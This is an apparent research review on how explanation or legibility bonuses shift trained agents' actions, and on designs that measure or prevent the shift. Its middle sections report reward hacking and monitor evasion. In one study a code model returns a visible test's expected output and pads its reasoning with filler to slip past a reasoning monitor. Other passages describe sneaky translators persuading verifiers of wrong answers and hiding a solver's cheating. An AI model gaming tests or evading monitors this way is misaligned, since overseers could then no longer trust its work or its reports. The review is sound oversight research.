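A complete proof with a perfect assessment earns a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model fully admits the flaws and 0 if it claims the proof is complete. A complete proof that the model calls worthless still earns 0.76. The bonus therefore favors honesty without making a wrong proof worth more than a right one, provided that the verifier's scores are accurate.

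The verifier's training included a similar bonus. At first the verifier earned reward only for giving a proof the same grade as human experts did, so it could justify a correct low grade with invented flaws. Shao and colleagues then multiplied its reward by a score for whether the flaws were real and justified the grade. The average quality of its explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the model that measured the quality also supplied the training reward.

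The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results required a search with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

Training for rigor is clearly compatible with strong performance, but the researchers don't report results for a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, so that reward's contribution is unknown. Rewarding rigor also sacrifices little, because rigor is most of what a proof is for. The proofs may still be hard to read. The prover started as a copy of the verifier, so the two are the same size, and Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions.

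### The expert who does what is expected

Economists have studied how judging an agent's actions can make its decisions worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who works for an employer and cares only about seeming able. The state of the world is 0 or 1. The expert receives a private signal about the state and chooses action 0 or 1. The action succeeds if it matches the state. The expert may be good or bad, and neither the expert nor the employer knows which.

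In Prat's main example, the two states are equally likely, and so are good and bad experts. A bad expert's signal is a coin toss. A good expert's signal is always correct in state 1 but is also a coin toss in state 0. A signal of 1 is therefore evidence of ability.

If the employer sees only whether the action succeeded, the expert does best by following the signal, and succeeds 5/8 of the time. Suppose instead that the employer also sees the action and expects the expert to follow the signal. The employer's belief that the expert is good would then be:

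| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Action 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In state 1, action 1 succeeds and action 0 fails, so action 1 gives the expert a reputation of 2/3 instead of 0. In state 0, both actions give a reputation of 1/2. Even an expert with a signal of 0 therefore has a reason to choose action 1. In equilibrium, the expert ignores the signal, succeeds only half the time, and reveals nothing about their ability.

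Seeing the action does harm only when one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other. If a good expert were right at least 75% of the time in state 0, following the signal would be an equilibrium again, and the employer would benefit from seeing the action. Prat also shows that experts are less tempted to conform when the employer is more likely to observe the consequences. However, Fox and Van Weelden find in *Costly transparency* that observing consequences can leave the employer worse off when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

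### Does this apply to a trained policy?

A judge's score can affect a trained policy in the same way that reputation affects a person with a career. The main difference is that most trained agents also earn a task reward. Suppose success earns 1, the designers add β times the judge's belief that the agent is good, and the judge always assumes that the agent follows its signal. After a signal of 0, action 0 succeeds with probability 2/3 and action 1 with probability 1/3, so ignoring the signal lowers the expected task reward by 1/3. How much reputation the agent gains by ignoring it depends on what the judge sees.

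| The judge sees | Reputation gained by ignoring the signal | The agent ignores the signal when β is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome | −1/15 | never large enough |
| The action and the outcome | 2/9 | above 1.5 |
| Only the action | 4/15 | above 1.25 |

A human employer may notice that every expert now chooses action 1 and stop treating it as a sign of ability, but a judge model that isn't retrained will keep rewarding it.

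The model fits a trained policy best when the agent knows something the judge can't check and the judge already has a view of what a competent agent would do. The grid robot meets both conditions if it can't tell the observer about its arm.

### What separates the two cases

MONA's overseer judges actions without seeing their outcomes, which is the arrangement most likely to produce conformity according to the last table. MONA's results are compatible with Prat's because the two rest on different assumptions about outcomes. The employer in Prat's model observes the true consequence, whereas the agent in the MONA experiments could write its own tests or block the camera, so a good measured outcome was poor evidence of success.

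A shift toward explainable actions is therefore most likely to help when the agent can influence how its success is measured, or when the measure leaves out something important. When the reward is exact, as in Go, the agent gives up good actions and gains nothing, unless the clarity is useful in itself.

The judge's low scores must also reflect problems with the action rather than gaps in the judge's knowledge. A verifier that finds a false step in a proof has evidence that the proof is wrong, but an observer may give the robot's detour a low score only because they forgot about its arm. Designers can narrow these gaps by letting the agent give its reasons in a form the judge can check.

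The decision is hardest when the reward is unreliable and the agent detects things its judge misses. A medical system might recommend an unusual treatment because it detected a pattern that doctors missed, or because its training reward counted short-term test results instead of recovery. The choice depends on how often such recommendations are mistaken and how much harm the mistakes do. With the figures in the three-action example, if a mistake is worth 0, the unexplained action A is better than B as long as its chance of being a mistake is below about 16%. If a mistake does harm worth −1, the limit falls to about 10%.

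## How can one measure whether the bonus changed the actions?

To decide whether a shift is worth having, designers need to know which actions the bonus changed and how much task value each change gained or lost. To find this out, they need to compare the agent with agents trained in the same way but without the bonus. Comparing the agent before and after training isn't enough, because training changes an agent's actions even without a bonus.

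### Matched runs

The comparison has five steps:

1. Train several agents with the bonus and several without it. Keep everything else the same, including the starting network, the tasks and the amount of training. Use the same random seeds in both groups. (A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.)
2. Collect situations that no agent saw in training, half from running agents of each group.
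3. Record which action every agent takes in each situation.
4. Where the actions differ, estimate the task value of each one, leaving out the bonus.
5. Compare the differences between the groups with the differences among agents trained without the bonus.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a design of this kind, with ten runs per condition. It also included models trained on a version of the task without the loophole. This comparison is useful when the task reward may be faulty, because it shows how an agent behaves when cheating earns no reward.

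*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes how to find states where two agents moving through an environment would choose different actions. The researchers let one agent act and check at every state what the other would have done. When the two disagree, the other agent acts for a few steps and then returns to the first agent's path. The researchers then swap the roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up. For example, a grid robot that always goes straight never reaches the middle of the detour.

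Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by how much the two agents' later positions differ in value. Two cars that overtake on different sides may end up in the same place, so that disagreement hardly matters. Amitai and Amir take the values from the agents' own Q-functions, but if an agent was trained with a bonus, its Q-values include that bonus. Designers can instead estimate the values by trying each action many times, following the same policy afterwards, and averaging only the task reward. For a language model, an answer key or a set of hidden tests can supply the value.

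### Where the loss falls

Suppose agents trained with and without the bonus choose different actions in 180 of 1,000 situations. In 120 of these the actions are equally good, and in the other 60 the action of the agent trained with the bonus is worth 0.20 less. The total loss is 12, or an average of 0.012 per decision over the 1,000 situations.

That average is small, but the loss may be concentrated in one type of situation. If all 60 bad changes fall among 75 emergencies, the average loss in an emergency is 12 ÷ 75 = 0.16. Gains can also cancel losses. If the new action were worth 0.20 more in 60 of the 120 ties, the average loss would be zero, even though 60 situations had become worse. It is therefore better to count ties, gains and losses separately for each type of situation.

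The simple average also treats all situations as equally common. A result called the performance difference lemma gives the exact effect on the return:

loss in return = Σ visits(s) · [V(s) − Q(s, new action)]

Here V and Q are the task values under the policy trained without the bonus, and visits(s) is the average number of times per episode that the new policy reaches state s, with later visits discounted. As in the earlier four-state example, a small loss in a common state can outweigh a large loss in a rare state. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses the lemma to bound how much an agent can lose when its preferred action changes in a few states.

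Estimated values are almost never exactly equal, so designers also have to decide what counts as a tie, preferably before seeing the results. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) treats a disagreement between two agents as a matter of preference if both are confident, value the situation similarly, and value the outcomes similarly some steps later.

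### How much do agents differ without a bonus?

Two agents can choose different actions in many situations even if neither was trained with the bonus. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), a single training update to a Q-learning network for Atari games typically changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. If two agents trained without the bonus differ in 170 of the 1,000 situations, then 180 differences between an agent trained with the bonus and one trained without it are hardly evidence that the bonus changed the actions. They are much stronger evidence if the two agents trained without the bonus differ in only 40. If every agent trained without the bonus brakes in some situation and every agent trained with it changes lanes, the bonus is the likely cause.

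A policy that chooses partly at random can select different actions in the same situation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that when a model answered the same question twice, the answers differed 4% of the time for one model and 2.1% for another.

Seeds also affect how well a model performs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and its accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or method. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model's harmfulness score after otherwise identical training could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

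This variation determines how many runs are necessary. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (3.24 · σ ÷ Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. To detect the average loss of 0.012, designers would need about 6 runs per group if σ is 0.006, and 21 if σ is 0.012. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per group for their largest effect and 40 for one of 3.2 points, which they could not afford. Testing more situations doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand situations still provide only one comparison between two runs.

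### Better explanations or easier actions?

When the explanation score rises, the agent may have learned to explain the same actions better, or it may have switched to actions that are easier to explain. To separate the two effects, designers can take an explainer trained with the bonus and one trained without it, and have each explain the actions chosen under both kinds of training. If one network both acts and explains, a copy of it can explain an action that another copy chose.

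The table shows illustrative scores.

| | Old explainer | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Old actions | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| New actions | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The score rises by 0.25 in total. Changing the actions first adds 0.12, and then changing the explainer adds 0.13. Changing the explainer first adds 0.15, and then changing the actions adds 0.10. The actions therefore account for 0.12 or 0.10 of the rise, depending on the order, so designers should report both figures.

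*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with the same problem in bank forecasts. One remedy it describes is to average over all possible orders, which here gives Shapley values of 0.11 for the actions and 0.14 for the explainer. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) presents the case for keeping the joint effect separate, since it belongs to neither factor. The rise would then consist of 0.12 from the actions, 0.15 from the explainer, and −0.02 from their overlap.

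The new explainer may score poorly on the old actions only because it has had no practice with them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar problem by training a fresh explainer. They had trained a language model to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed, using examples that described its original behavior. The trained model's explanations matched its new behavior about 88% of the time and its original behavior 78.5% of the time. To test whether this was simply because the new behavior was easier to explain, they trained a copy of the original model to explain the new behavior. The copy also reached 78.5%, so the new behavior was apparently no easier.

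Their experiment also shows why the actions need checking even when training targets only the explanations. Without any restraint on its answers, the model's behavior matched the original on only about 54% of questions, where a match required the same answer both with and without the hint. With a penalty for departing from the original answers, it matched on about 86%.

Hase and Potts used a simpler check that doesn't require separating the explainer from the actions. They rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a second model, the simulator, predict its answer to an altered question. They also had the simulator predict that answer from the model's original answer alone. If those predictions improve during training, the model's answers have become more predictable. The gain came from the reasoning in six of eight comparisons and from the answers in the other two, which used questions about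 everyday ethics and law. Training usually changed the model's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, so accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of this shift.

The weight of their reward could also change the answers. In the tests with hints, they gave extra weight to reasoning that led the simulator to the right prediction when the answer alone had misled it. This happened mostly when the model had followed a hint, so too large a weight could teach the model to follow hints more often. They chose a weight of 5, which kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models.

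### The same score with very different behavior

Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a good score can reveal little about actions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. The model earned its task reward by passing the visible test, so it could cheat by writing a program that just returned that test's expected result.

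A cheating model can settle on its program almost at once, so the researchers penalized settling early. Their monitor cut off the written reasoning partway, had a frozen copy of the model write the program immediately, and measured how often the result matched the program the model eventually wrote. One version used five cutoff points, and the other used one, a quarter of the way through. Before training, both versions distinguished cheating from honest outputs moderately well. Given one of each, the five-cutoff version scored the cheating output higher about 75% of the time, and the one-cutoff version did so about 73% of the time.

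Zhou and Tao trained three models with each version, changing only the seed, and examined 128 final outputs from each. Without a monitor, the median score was 1, and 98.4% of programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor | Seed | Median score | Passed the visible test but failed a hidden one | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cutoffs | 0 | 0.000 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
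| Five cutoffs | 1 | 0.000 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cutoffs | 2 | 0.000 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cutoff | 0 | 0.000 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cutoff | 1 | 0.000 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cutoff | 2 | 0.000 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was the same in all six runs, although the share of programs that passed only the visible test ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The average score was also a poor measure of misbehavior. With one cutoff, it was 0.020 in the run with the most misbehavior and 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two runs.

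The models had learned to delay the cheating past the cutoffs by starting with filler. In one run, all 128 outputs began with a generic statement about carefully reading the tests, and nearly all the programs that failed a hidden test still returned the visible test's expected result.

Three seeds per version show that both outcomes can occur, but not how often. The better runs still included some cheating, and might have become worse after the 120 training steps. The score also measures how early a model settles on its answer, not how good its explanation is. Still, a good explanation score alone would not show that an explanation bonus improved conduct, because training can likewise raise that score without improving the actions. In this experiment, only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. A monitor can also miss misbehavior when the model was not trained against that monitor, as in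 most of Yan and Hewitt's cases with faulty rewards.

### Controls for the explanation score

The explanation score also needs to be checked, first with a judge that was not used in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that a training judge's score is bound to rise, so it uses two judges from different model families to score the answers again without the training rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for improving an agent's prompt made the agent open every explanation with certain keywords because the judge favored them. The explanation score rose, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

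The comparison needs to control for explanation length because some judges prefer longer text. *QUBRIC* (2026) found this preference in one of the models it used as a training judge. In one of Hase and Potts's experiments, reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words. Researchers can give both groups the same word limit or compare only explanations of similar length.

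People should also judge a sample of the explanations without knowing which group each came from. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge model matched human labels exactly 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An outside judge can do better. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge from another model family agreed with blind human labels on 91.1% of decisions about relevance and 80.0% of those about factual support, but the labels covered only 48 examples and came from a single author. On the same 12 tasks, this judge measured an improvement of 0.129, compared with 0.069 for the original judge.

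For a readable policy, the direct test of simulatability is to have people predict its actions in new situations.

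## Which designs stop the explanation from steering the action?

Matched runs can show that an explanation bonus changed an agent's actions, but designers may prefer to prevent the change. The bonus can outweigh the task reward only if the part of the system that chooses the action is also rewarded for the explanation. *Decoupling* means training the agent so that the explanation score cannot influence its choice of action. The most direct way is to have one model choose the action and another explain it.

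### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues found that training for checkable solutions lowered accuracy, and then proposed splitting the work between two models. One would solve the problem in rough notes, and the other would turn the notes into a well-written proof. Leaving the first model's reasoning alone might also avoid teaching it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first trained a *solver*, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then froze its weights. A second model, the *translator*, reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a version for a weaker model, the *verifier*, to check. As in joint training, the verifier has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a sneaky translator tries to convince it of a wrong answer. Only the helpful role changes. It becomes a faithful translator,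 which must convince the verifier while keeping the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The solver's reward does not depend on the verifier's scores, so the weight β on its explanations is zero. The translator's reward does depend on them, but changing the solver's answer never gives the translator a higher reward than keeping it.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an ideal version of the game in which the verifier moves first. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right and rejects every text whose answer is wrong. The solver may still be wrong, but the verifier would then reject the translation. The proof relies on the existence of a verifier that makes no mistakes. A verifier that knew all the answers would qualify without reading the steps, so the theorem doesn't show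 that people could follow the translations.

On the 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with its translator, compared with 22.3% for the jointly trained prover. The translator kept all but about two of the solver's answers (99.8%), so it preserved almost all of the accuracy that joint training lost. This was easy because the prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. These figures do not show whether the translator made the text easier to check.

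The evidence on that question is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to fool the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The faithful translator's text became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee had no human judges, and in one of their examples the wrong solution looks more complete than the right one. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver multiplied to get 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version listed the 42 books and the 126 books and then gave the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126, which is the result of the last step.

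The comparison with joint training is also uneven, since the joint prover could not reason before it wrote its proof. The models were small, and the solver and translator were both based on Llama-2-7b-chat, which dates from 2023. The experiment doesn't show whether a translator could make a much stronger solver's work checkable, since that solver's reasoning might be too difficult for the translator to simplify.

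### When the solver is wrong

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still had to keep its answer. In the ideal game, the translator earns more for a convincing text even when the answer is wrong, so only the verifier protects the reader. Kim and Lee changed this in the reward they actually used, which adapts the signed relative reward of the original experiment. Here v is a version's verifier score minus the average for its group of versions, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the faithful role, a version that keeps the solver's answer earns

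- v, if the solver is right and v is above 0
- −v, if the solver is wrong and v is above 0
- −2, if v is 0 or less

The table applies this to four versions with illustrative scores.

| Verifier score | v | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing version earns less than a mildly convincing one, but both still earn more than the two unconvincing versions. This is because above-average versions earn −v and below-average ones earn −2, and v can't exceed about 1.7 in the groups of four that Kim and Lee used. The change of sign therefore weakens the pressure to defend wrong answers well but doesn't reverse it. Giving every version −v would favor the least convincing one.

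The translator also has to detect when the solver is wrong without access to the right answer, which is used only to calculate the reward. If it can't, it will defend wrong answers as well as right ones.

### A justification is not a report

The translator is prompted to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator can supply a sound, legible derivation that the solver never used.

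Suppose a solver passes a set of programming tests by returning their expected results, and its rough notes mention this. A translator rewarded for convincing text would get more reward by leaving out the cheating. Designers who use a translator should therefore keep the solver's notes and have a monitor read them. The notes may also be incomplete, as Yan and Hewitt found with reasoning that nobody had rewarded.

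### A limit on what each action may cost

A translator can't help a robot whose movement is itself the message. Designers who want legible movement have to accept some action shift, but they can limit what it costs. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, look for the most legible policy in which every action a satisfies

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ δ

V\* and Q\* are the task values V and Q under the best policy. In every state, the agent may choose only actions whose value is within δ of the best action's value.

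They point out that without a limit on how much value the agent can give up for legibility, the most legible policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In their example, a car approaches an intersection where an oncoming driver is waiting to turn, and speeds up to show that it won't yield. If only legibility counts, the car may not stop even when the one ahead of it slows down, causing a crash that a limit on lost value would prevent.

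The grid robot's detour is worth 1 more than the straight route, so any δ below 1 keeps the robot on the detour, no matter how sensible the straight route looks.

Small losses can still add up. The performance difference lemma gives the total loss as the sum, over all states, of the loss in each state times the number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. The loss in each state is at most δ. A task with N steps and no discounting has N visits, so the total loss is at most Nδ. With a discount factor γ, the discounted visits add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ).

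Suppose δ is 0.5 and a robot has to travel ten cells along a paved path with gravel beside it. The penalty is 1 for each paved cell and 1.5 for each gravel cell. Staying on the gravel makes the robot's destination clearer. The robot could return to the paving at any step, so each gravel cell is 0.5 worse than the best choice, which the limit allows. After ten gravel cells, the total penalty is 15 instead of 10, and this loss of 5 is the most the bound permits. With γ = 0.9, the bound is also 5 for a task of any length, though the discounted loss over these ten steps is only about 3.3.

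To guarantee a total loss of no more than 0.5, the designers would have to set δ at 0.05. The robot could then never step on the gravel, even if one step would settle the observer's doubts. A limit on the total, like the threshold that Rani and colleagues used, would allow one such step but not ten. Miura and Zilberstein chose to limit each action because that is easier to compute. Their agent tracks both its own situation and the observer's beliefs, and the standard method for limiting the total needs a separate variable for every combination of the two that the agent can reach.

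The limit gives no protection in a task that ends only when the robot reaches its goal. If every step carries a penalty of 1, a step away from the goal adds 2 to the total penalty, because the robot has to come back. With δ = 2, the robot could move back and forth forever without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee also depends on accurate Q-values. If each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1, an action that appears to be 0.5 worse than the best may really be 0.7 worse, and the possible loss over ten steps rises from 5 to 7. If δ is zero, the agent uses legibility only to choose between actions that tie for best, so it gives up no estimated reward, though the tied actions may not be equally good.

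### Training an explainer on recorded decisions

If the explanation is text, designers can finish training the policy first, record its decisions and then train an explainer on the records. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents in a combat game and for language models answering multiple-choice questions. The explainer is given the situation but not the decision, so it can't just repeat what the agent did. Another language model reads the explanation and estimates the probability of each possible decision. The higher its estimate for the actual decision, the larger the explainer's reward. The explainer also gets a reward for each sentence. A sentence that raises the probability of the actual decision from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, contributes 0.3.

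The reading model's estimates are noisy, so Yang and colleagues trained another model to smooth them. Performance fell by 6.9% to 12.4% when they used the raw estimates instead. The complete method did 1.9% to 18.2% better than other ways of training an explainer, and people rated its explanations highest.

Training a separate network to explain a recorded policy can't change that policy, so it doesn't affect which actions the policy selects. Using one network to choose actions and explain them doesn't give this protection, as Guo and colleagues found when they trained a model to explain its own answers.

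An explanation can predict an action well and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the grid robot takes detours because of its arm, and the floor on the straight route is wet whenever it detours. "The floor is wet" then predicts the detour as well as the true reason does, and the explainer earns the same reward for either. The recorded decisions alone would not show which reason is true, but a test that changed the floor and the arm separately would.

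### Adding an observer after training

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, also leave the trained networks unchanged, but their method does change the actions. They start with several finished policies, each with a different aim, and a model of an observer who tries to work out which policy the agent is following. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest

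Q(s, a) + α log P(true policy | s, a)

P is the probability the modelled observer assigns to the true policy after seeing the action. An action that several of the policies would take leaves the observer unsure, so it scores lower.

In the main test, an agent moved through tunnels with patches of four colors. It received a reward of 1 for each cell of its own color and −10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the run. The table shows the results for increasing values of the weight α.

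| α | Observer's belief in the true policy | Share of the possible reward | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent performs noticeably worse only when α is high. The reward column supports this, but the share of runs that ended in a collision (last column) rose from 1% to 5% even at α = 0.1. Between α = 1 and α = 5, it rose from 5% to 13%, while the observer's belief improved by only 0.03.

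The size of the penalty helps explain this. If all four policies would take an action, the observer's belief stays at 25%, and log 0.25 is about −1.39. At α = 5, the penalty is therefore about 6.9, as much as the agent earns from about seven colored cells. The agent may then take risks near obstacles to avoid looking like a policy that seeks another color.

Unlike a bonus during training, the method keeps the original Q-values, so designers can see in every state which action the agent would have taken without the observer and how much the change lowers the expected return. They could also combine the two methods by rejecting any change that lowers it by more than δ. If the shift is harmful, they can set α to zero to restore the original policy.

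The observer in these tests used the same Q-values as the agent. Persiani and Hellström's method allows the observer to have different Q-values, but designers would have to find out what people expect. The experiments also included no human participants, so the modelled observer's belief is only weak evidence of whether people would recognize the agent's aim.

### Removing the incentive to please the judge

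An explanation can affect the reward even if nobody adds a bonus for it. Suppose a medical system earns its reward when a doctor follows its recommendation and the patient improves. Doctors are more likely to follow a recommendation they understand, so the system gains by recommending familiar treatments.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method for such cases. They call part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to do harm by manipulating, such as a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* counts all of an action's effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. The designers estimate how that part would have developed after some default action and score every possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

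In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores each action as if the person were still on the short path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

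In the medical system, the doctor's willingness to follow the advice can be difficult to handle, because a recommendation that the doctor ignores brings no benefit. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Treatment | Benefit if followed | Chance that the doctor follows it | Ordinary reward | Reward with the chance fixed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Unusual | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.72 |

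The system recommends the standard treatment under the ordinary reward and the unusual treatment, which is better for the patient, under the path-specific reward. But half of the doctors still ignore the advice to use the unusual treatment, so the benefit to patients falls from 0.63 to 0.40. The path-specific reward removes the system's incentive to recommend what the doctors prefer, but it doesn't change their preferences. A separately trained explainer would have to raise the chance of acceptance to about 79% before patients were better off than under the ordinary reward.

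For an ordinary explanation bonus, which is simpler to handle, the method replaces the bonus, βE(a), with the same constant for every action, so it no longer affects which action the agent chooses. Applying the explanation's reward only to the explanation, as Zhan and colleagues did with summaries and tool requests, has much the same effect.

For more complicated cases, the designers need to draw a diagram of what influences what and decide which parts are delicate. When the consequences unfold over several steps, they generally can't measure the necessary effects in experiments, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. The method also doesn't forbid side effects, so an agent with no incentive to choose explainable actions may still come to choose them, for instance because one network produces both the actions and the explanations.

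### Questioning a model that no longer changes

Checking can also begin after all training has finished. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a person questions a fixed model about a fixed claim and decides whether to accept it. The person keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1. After each passed check, they divide the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check, allowing for their own mistakes. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1 divided by the tolerated error rate, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. If a check fails or time runs out, they reject the claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a threshold of 20, the person has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model answers.

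The model can't learn what the person likes, so its answers don't shift, but the set of answers that people use does. Two of Zhang and colleagues' examples show how much depends on the type of claim. In one, a quick random test checks the product of two large matrices and exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Each time the product passes, the evidence that it is correct nearly doubles, and five passes are enough to accept it. With the reliability they assume for the model and the person, a correct product has at least a 91% chance of being accepted.

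The other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the reviewer checks correctly 90% of the time, each pass strengthens the evidence for the schedule by less than 1%, so acceptance takes more than 300 passes. A reviewer with time for only 20 checks would reject every schedule, including perfect ones.

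Simulations that replaced the person with a language model also lost correct answers, although the model did not follow the formal procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions and accepted unchanged 101 of the 151 initially correct answers and 7 of the 47 wrong ones. On a harder set of 513 questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Using only the accepted answers would have improved accuracy on the first set and probably lowered it on the second.

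The 5% guarantee covers one review of one claim. The risk grows if a person keeps rejecting answers and asking for more until one passes. If each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of ten wrong answers passes is about 40%. Repeated requests also favor answers that are easy to check, even though the model never changes.

### How the explanation score can return

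A design can keep the explanation score out of a training run and still let it affect actions later, for example when designers use the score to choose between finished models. Suppose they train 20 solvers for correctness alone, give each a translator and release the pair with the best explanation score. Training didn't reward any solver for being explainable, but the score still affects which answers the public gets.

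Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed a similar effect with a different incentive. They trained a program only on its immediate results, in tasks where it could improve its future results by changing its surroundings. In one task, a deliberately bad prediction made later predictions easier. Ordinary training didn't teach the program to exploit this. But when they trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, this selection often produced programs that did, although performance was measured the same way. In a simulated news service, selection also made users' interests change faster.

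Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same news simulation to test their path-specific objective. They calculated the score used to choose which programs to copy as if users' interests had not responded to the recommendations. Interests then changed more slowly, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still changed somewhat, because even random recommendations affected what users liked. Designers could treat explanations the same way by choosing between models on task performance alone.

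Selection matters only if explainable and unexplainable actions receive different scores. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) states that when training examples are chosen by a score, the effect on a trait depends on how much the trait's frequency varies with that score. If unusual treatments make up 20% of all recommendations but only 5% of the top scorers, keeping the top scorers reduces their share to 5%. If they make up 20% at every score, their share doesn't change. Designers can check for this variation before selecting anything, but finding none doesn't rule out a shift in behavior. In most of the paper's experiments, the trait hardly varied with the score, yet the models' behavior changed even without selection. The researchers attribute this to the way their procedure altered the training text.

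Later retraining can also let the explanation steer the action again. Developers often train a new model on the old model's outputs that people liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeating this raises the average value of whatever reward the people's choices reflect. If people approve only what they understand, their approval acts as a bonus for explainability, even if the developers never included one in the reward.

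Suppose half of a medical system's recommendations are unusual. Doctors see two at a time and keep one, always choosing a familiar one if there is one. The next model reproduces the mixture they kept. They keep an unusual one only when both are unusual, so the share of unusual recommendations falls from 50% to 25% after one round, 6% after two and less than 1% after three.

Adding data from a fixed, older source in every round slows this down. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) shows that this keeps the model closer to that source. If half of each round's training data came from the original medical system, the share of unusual recommendations would settle at about 29%. The doctors' preference would still have removed two fifths of the original unusual recommendations.
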